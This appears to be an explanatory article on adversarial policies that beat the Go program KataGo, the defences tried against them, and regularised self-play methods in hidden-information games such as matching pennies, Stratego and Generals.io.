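In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

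Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences:

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
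| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Different network architecture | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, KataGo usually beat every adversary it had trained against. But a separately trained adversary beat the final version with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. The defence still made attacks harder, since this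 adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions.

The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top professionals but was still vulnerable to the ring attack.

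Evidence from 2026 is anecdotal. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that in August Ke Jie, an eight-time champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, described beating top programs by deliberately playing like a beginner. He said people can win this way even after giving the program nine stones. KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July, but with a two-stone head start.

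### Why a strong program can be easy to beat

A program can be strong on average and still be exploitable, because an opponent can bring about the positions it plays worst, even if they rarely arise otherwise. Suppose a dangerous ring decides one self-play game in 10,000. Learning to judge it correctly would raise the program's win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training does little to correct the mistake. But an opponent that can build such a ring in every game will nearly always win.

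Self-play can miss such a weakness, even in a zero-sum game, because both players use the same network. If the network rates a ring as safe when defending, it also rates attacks on a ring as pointless, so the position seldom arises. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness for a similar reason. They suggest that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

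Narrow experience is a better explanation than the convolutional design, since the transformer had the same weakness, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. But narrow experience is only part of the explanation, because after nine rounds KataGo had seen many rings and still misjudged new ones that people find no harder to handle. It seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring instead of a rule that covers them all.

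More variety might still help. Defending against any one known attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of finding attacks, or a method such as PSRO that looks for them during training, but they tested neither.

### How a penalty stops the cycling

Both Go players see the whole board, so perfect play never requires a random move. In a game with hidden information, a player who always makes the same move in the same situation may reveal what is hidden. A good policy therefore often has to be random, as in matching pennies, and self-play may keep circling such a policy without reaching it.

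Regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, can stop this. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study a version called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, it chooses the policy π that maximises

average of q(a) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, πₜ).

Here q(a) is the expected reward for action a against the opponent's current policy, ρ is the reference policy, πₜ is the player's current policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, which often chooses every action with equal probability. The second limits how far the policy moves in one step.

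In matching pennies, let h₁ and h₂ be the two players' probabilities of showing heads, and let x = ln[h₁/(1 − h₁)] and y = ln[h₂/(1 − h₂)]. Both x and y are 0 when the players toss fair coins. With a 50/50 reference, the update becomes

new x = [x + 2η(2h₂ − 1)] / (1 + αη),

new y = [y − 2η(2h₁ − 1)] / (1 + αη).

The terms in h₁ and h₂ make the players' policies cycle around 50/50, while dividing by 1 + αη pulls both back towards it. Suppose player 1 starts at 60% heads and player 2 at 50%, with η = 0.1. Without the first penalty (α = 0), the swings grow, reaching about 66% heads after 100 steps. With α = 0.2, they shrink to about 52%. Sokota and colleagues prove that if both players use this update with small enough steps in a single-move game, their policies converge exponentially fast.

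They converge to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, which is usually not an equilibrium of the original game. Matching pennies avoids this problem only because 50/50 happens to be both the reference and the equilibrium. One remedy is to weaken the penalty gradually. Another is to keep moving the reference, as Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, do:

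1. Subtract η log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] from each player's reward for its own action a, and add the same quantity for the opponent's action, which keeps the game zero-sum. (Here η sets the strength of the penalty.)
2. Train until the policies settle.
3. Use the settled policies as the new references and repeat.

Their example is matching pennies with a very poor starting reference, in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. With η = 0.2, the policies settle as follows:

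| Round | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

The final policy can be used on its own, without a mixture of earlier versions.

The standard approach in poker is regret minimisation. A player's regret for an action is how much better that action would have done than what the player did. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) keeps regret low separately in every situation the player can distinguish. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies played then converges to an equilibrium, even if the latest strategy keeps changing. CFR has produced programs that beat poker professionals, again without a population of opponents. But adapting it to neural networks has been difficult, partly because the estimates it learns from vary so much from game to game.

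### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece meets an enemy piece. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind used the moving-reference method to train DeepNash, which plays Stratego without search. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place. Its opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had little reason to look for lasting weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

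A later program, Ataraxos, did much better. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained it by self-play, with a strong penalty and large updates at first and smaller ones later. They also trained a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It draws possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from that network's guesses.
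2. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, playing up to 40 moves ahead with its own policy on both sides.
3. It uses the results to make one more regularised update to its policy for the current position, and draws its move from the updated policy.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw, so he had time and incentive to look for weaknesses. Training cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues put the cost of DeepNash at $3 million to $4.5 million.

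When the researchers weakened the penalty too quickly in training, the policy lost most of its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. During search, removing the penalty that keeps the updated policy close to the trained one lowered the program's Elo rating from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it reached without any search.

Self-play has also succeeded in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

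### Self-play and population methods compared

Exploitability is how well a perfect opponent would do against a policy, so wins against people don't measure it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) measures it exactly in five games with hidden information, including a version of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. The games are small enough for a computer to find the perfect opponent for any policy. An exploitability of 0 means this opponent can only break even, and 1 means it always wins.

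The researchers tested three kinds of method:

- **Policy gradients.** Three general-purpose methods, including magnetic mirror descent, directly adjust one policy in self-play. All three reward randomness and limit the size of each update.
- **Methods based on past policies.** PSRO keeps a set of policies, while neural fictitious self-play trains one network to imitate the average of its past best responses.
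- **Other methods for hidden information.** These were a form of CFR and the moving-reference method behind DeepNash.

They tried 50 settings of each method in each game, then reran the best five with new random seeds, about 7,000 runs in all. The three policy-gradient methods did best overall and were about equal. Fictitious self-play and the DeepNash method matched them in a few cases, but PSRO was mostly far behind. In the noughts-and-crosses game, only about a tenth of the PSRO settings brought exploitability below 0.79, while a separate run of magnetic mirror descent reached an estimated 0.14.

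The amount of randomness had a large effect. Policy gradients worked best when the weight on randomness was between 0.05 and 0.2, while defaults in popular software range from 0 to 0.01. Unsuitable settings may therefore have led earlier researchers to conclude that plain self-play fails in these games. Theory has begun to support the method too. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that with a suitable policy-gradient method, at least one of the policies produced during self-play comes close to a regularised equilibrium.

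Populations may still be useful despite this comparison. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original form of PSRO, without the later improvements to how it chooses opponents and adds policies. Each run lasted 10 million steps, which PSRO has to divide among all the policies it trains. In preliminary runs, every method's exploitability was still falling at that point. Four of the five games are also quite similar.

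### A population or just varied play

A single policy that randomizes its moves can provide varied opponents. In matching pennies, playing against a fair coin is the same as playing against a population in which half always show heads and half always show tails. The results in games with hidden information are therefore evidence against needing a separate population, but not against needing varied play. Ataraxos became easier to exploit when its play lost variety too soon.

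Randomness in individual moves is unlikely to produce a long plan, however. If an attack takes 20 particular moves and the policy chooses each with probability 10%, the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. KataGo's self-play includes some randomness, but KataGo still did not learn to handle the ring attack. An adversary found the attack because it was trained with a reward for any win against KataGo. The exploiters in the AlphaStar league are similarly trained to beat other agents in the league, but whether a league would make a Go program safe remains untested.

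It is also unclear whether regularised self-play has kept Ataraxos free of similar weaknesses. Niemeijer had 20 games to find one, while the second adversary in Go trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on a single graphics processor. Training an adversary against a frozen copy of Ataraxos would be a much harder test than those 20 games.
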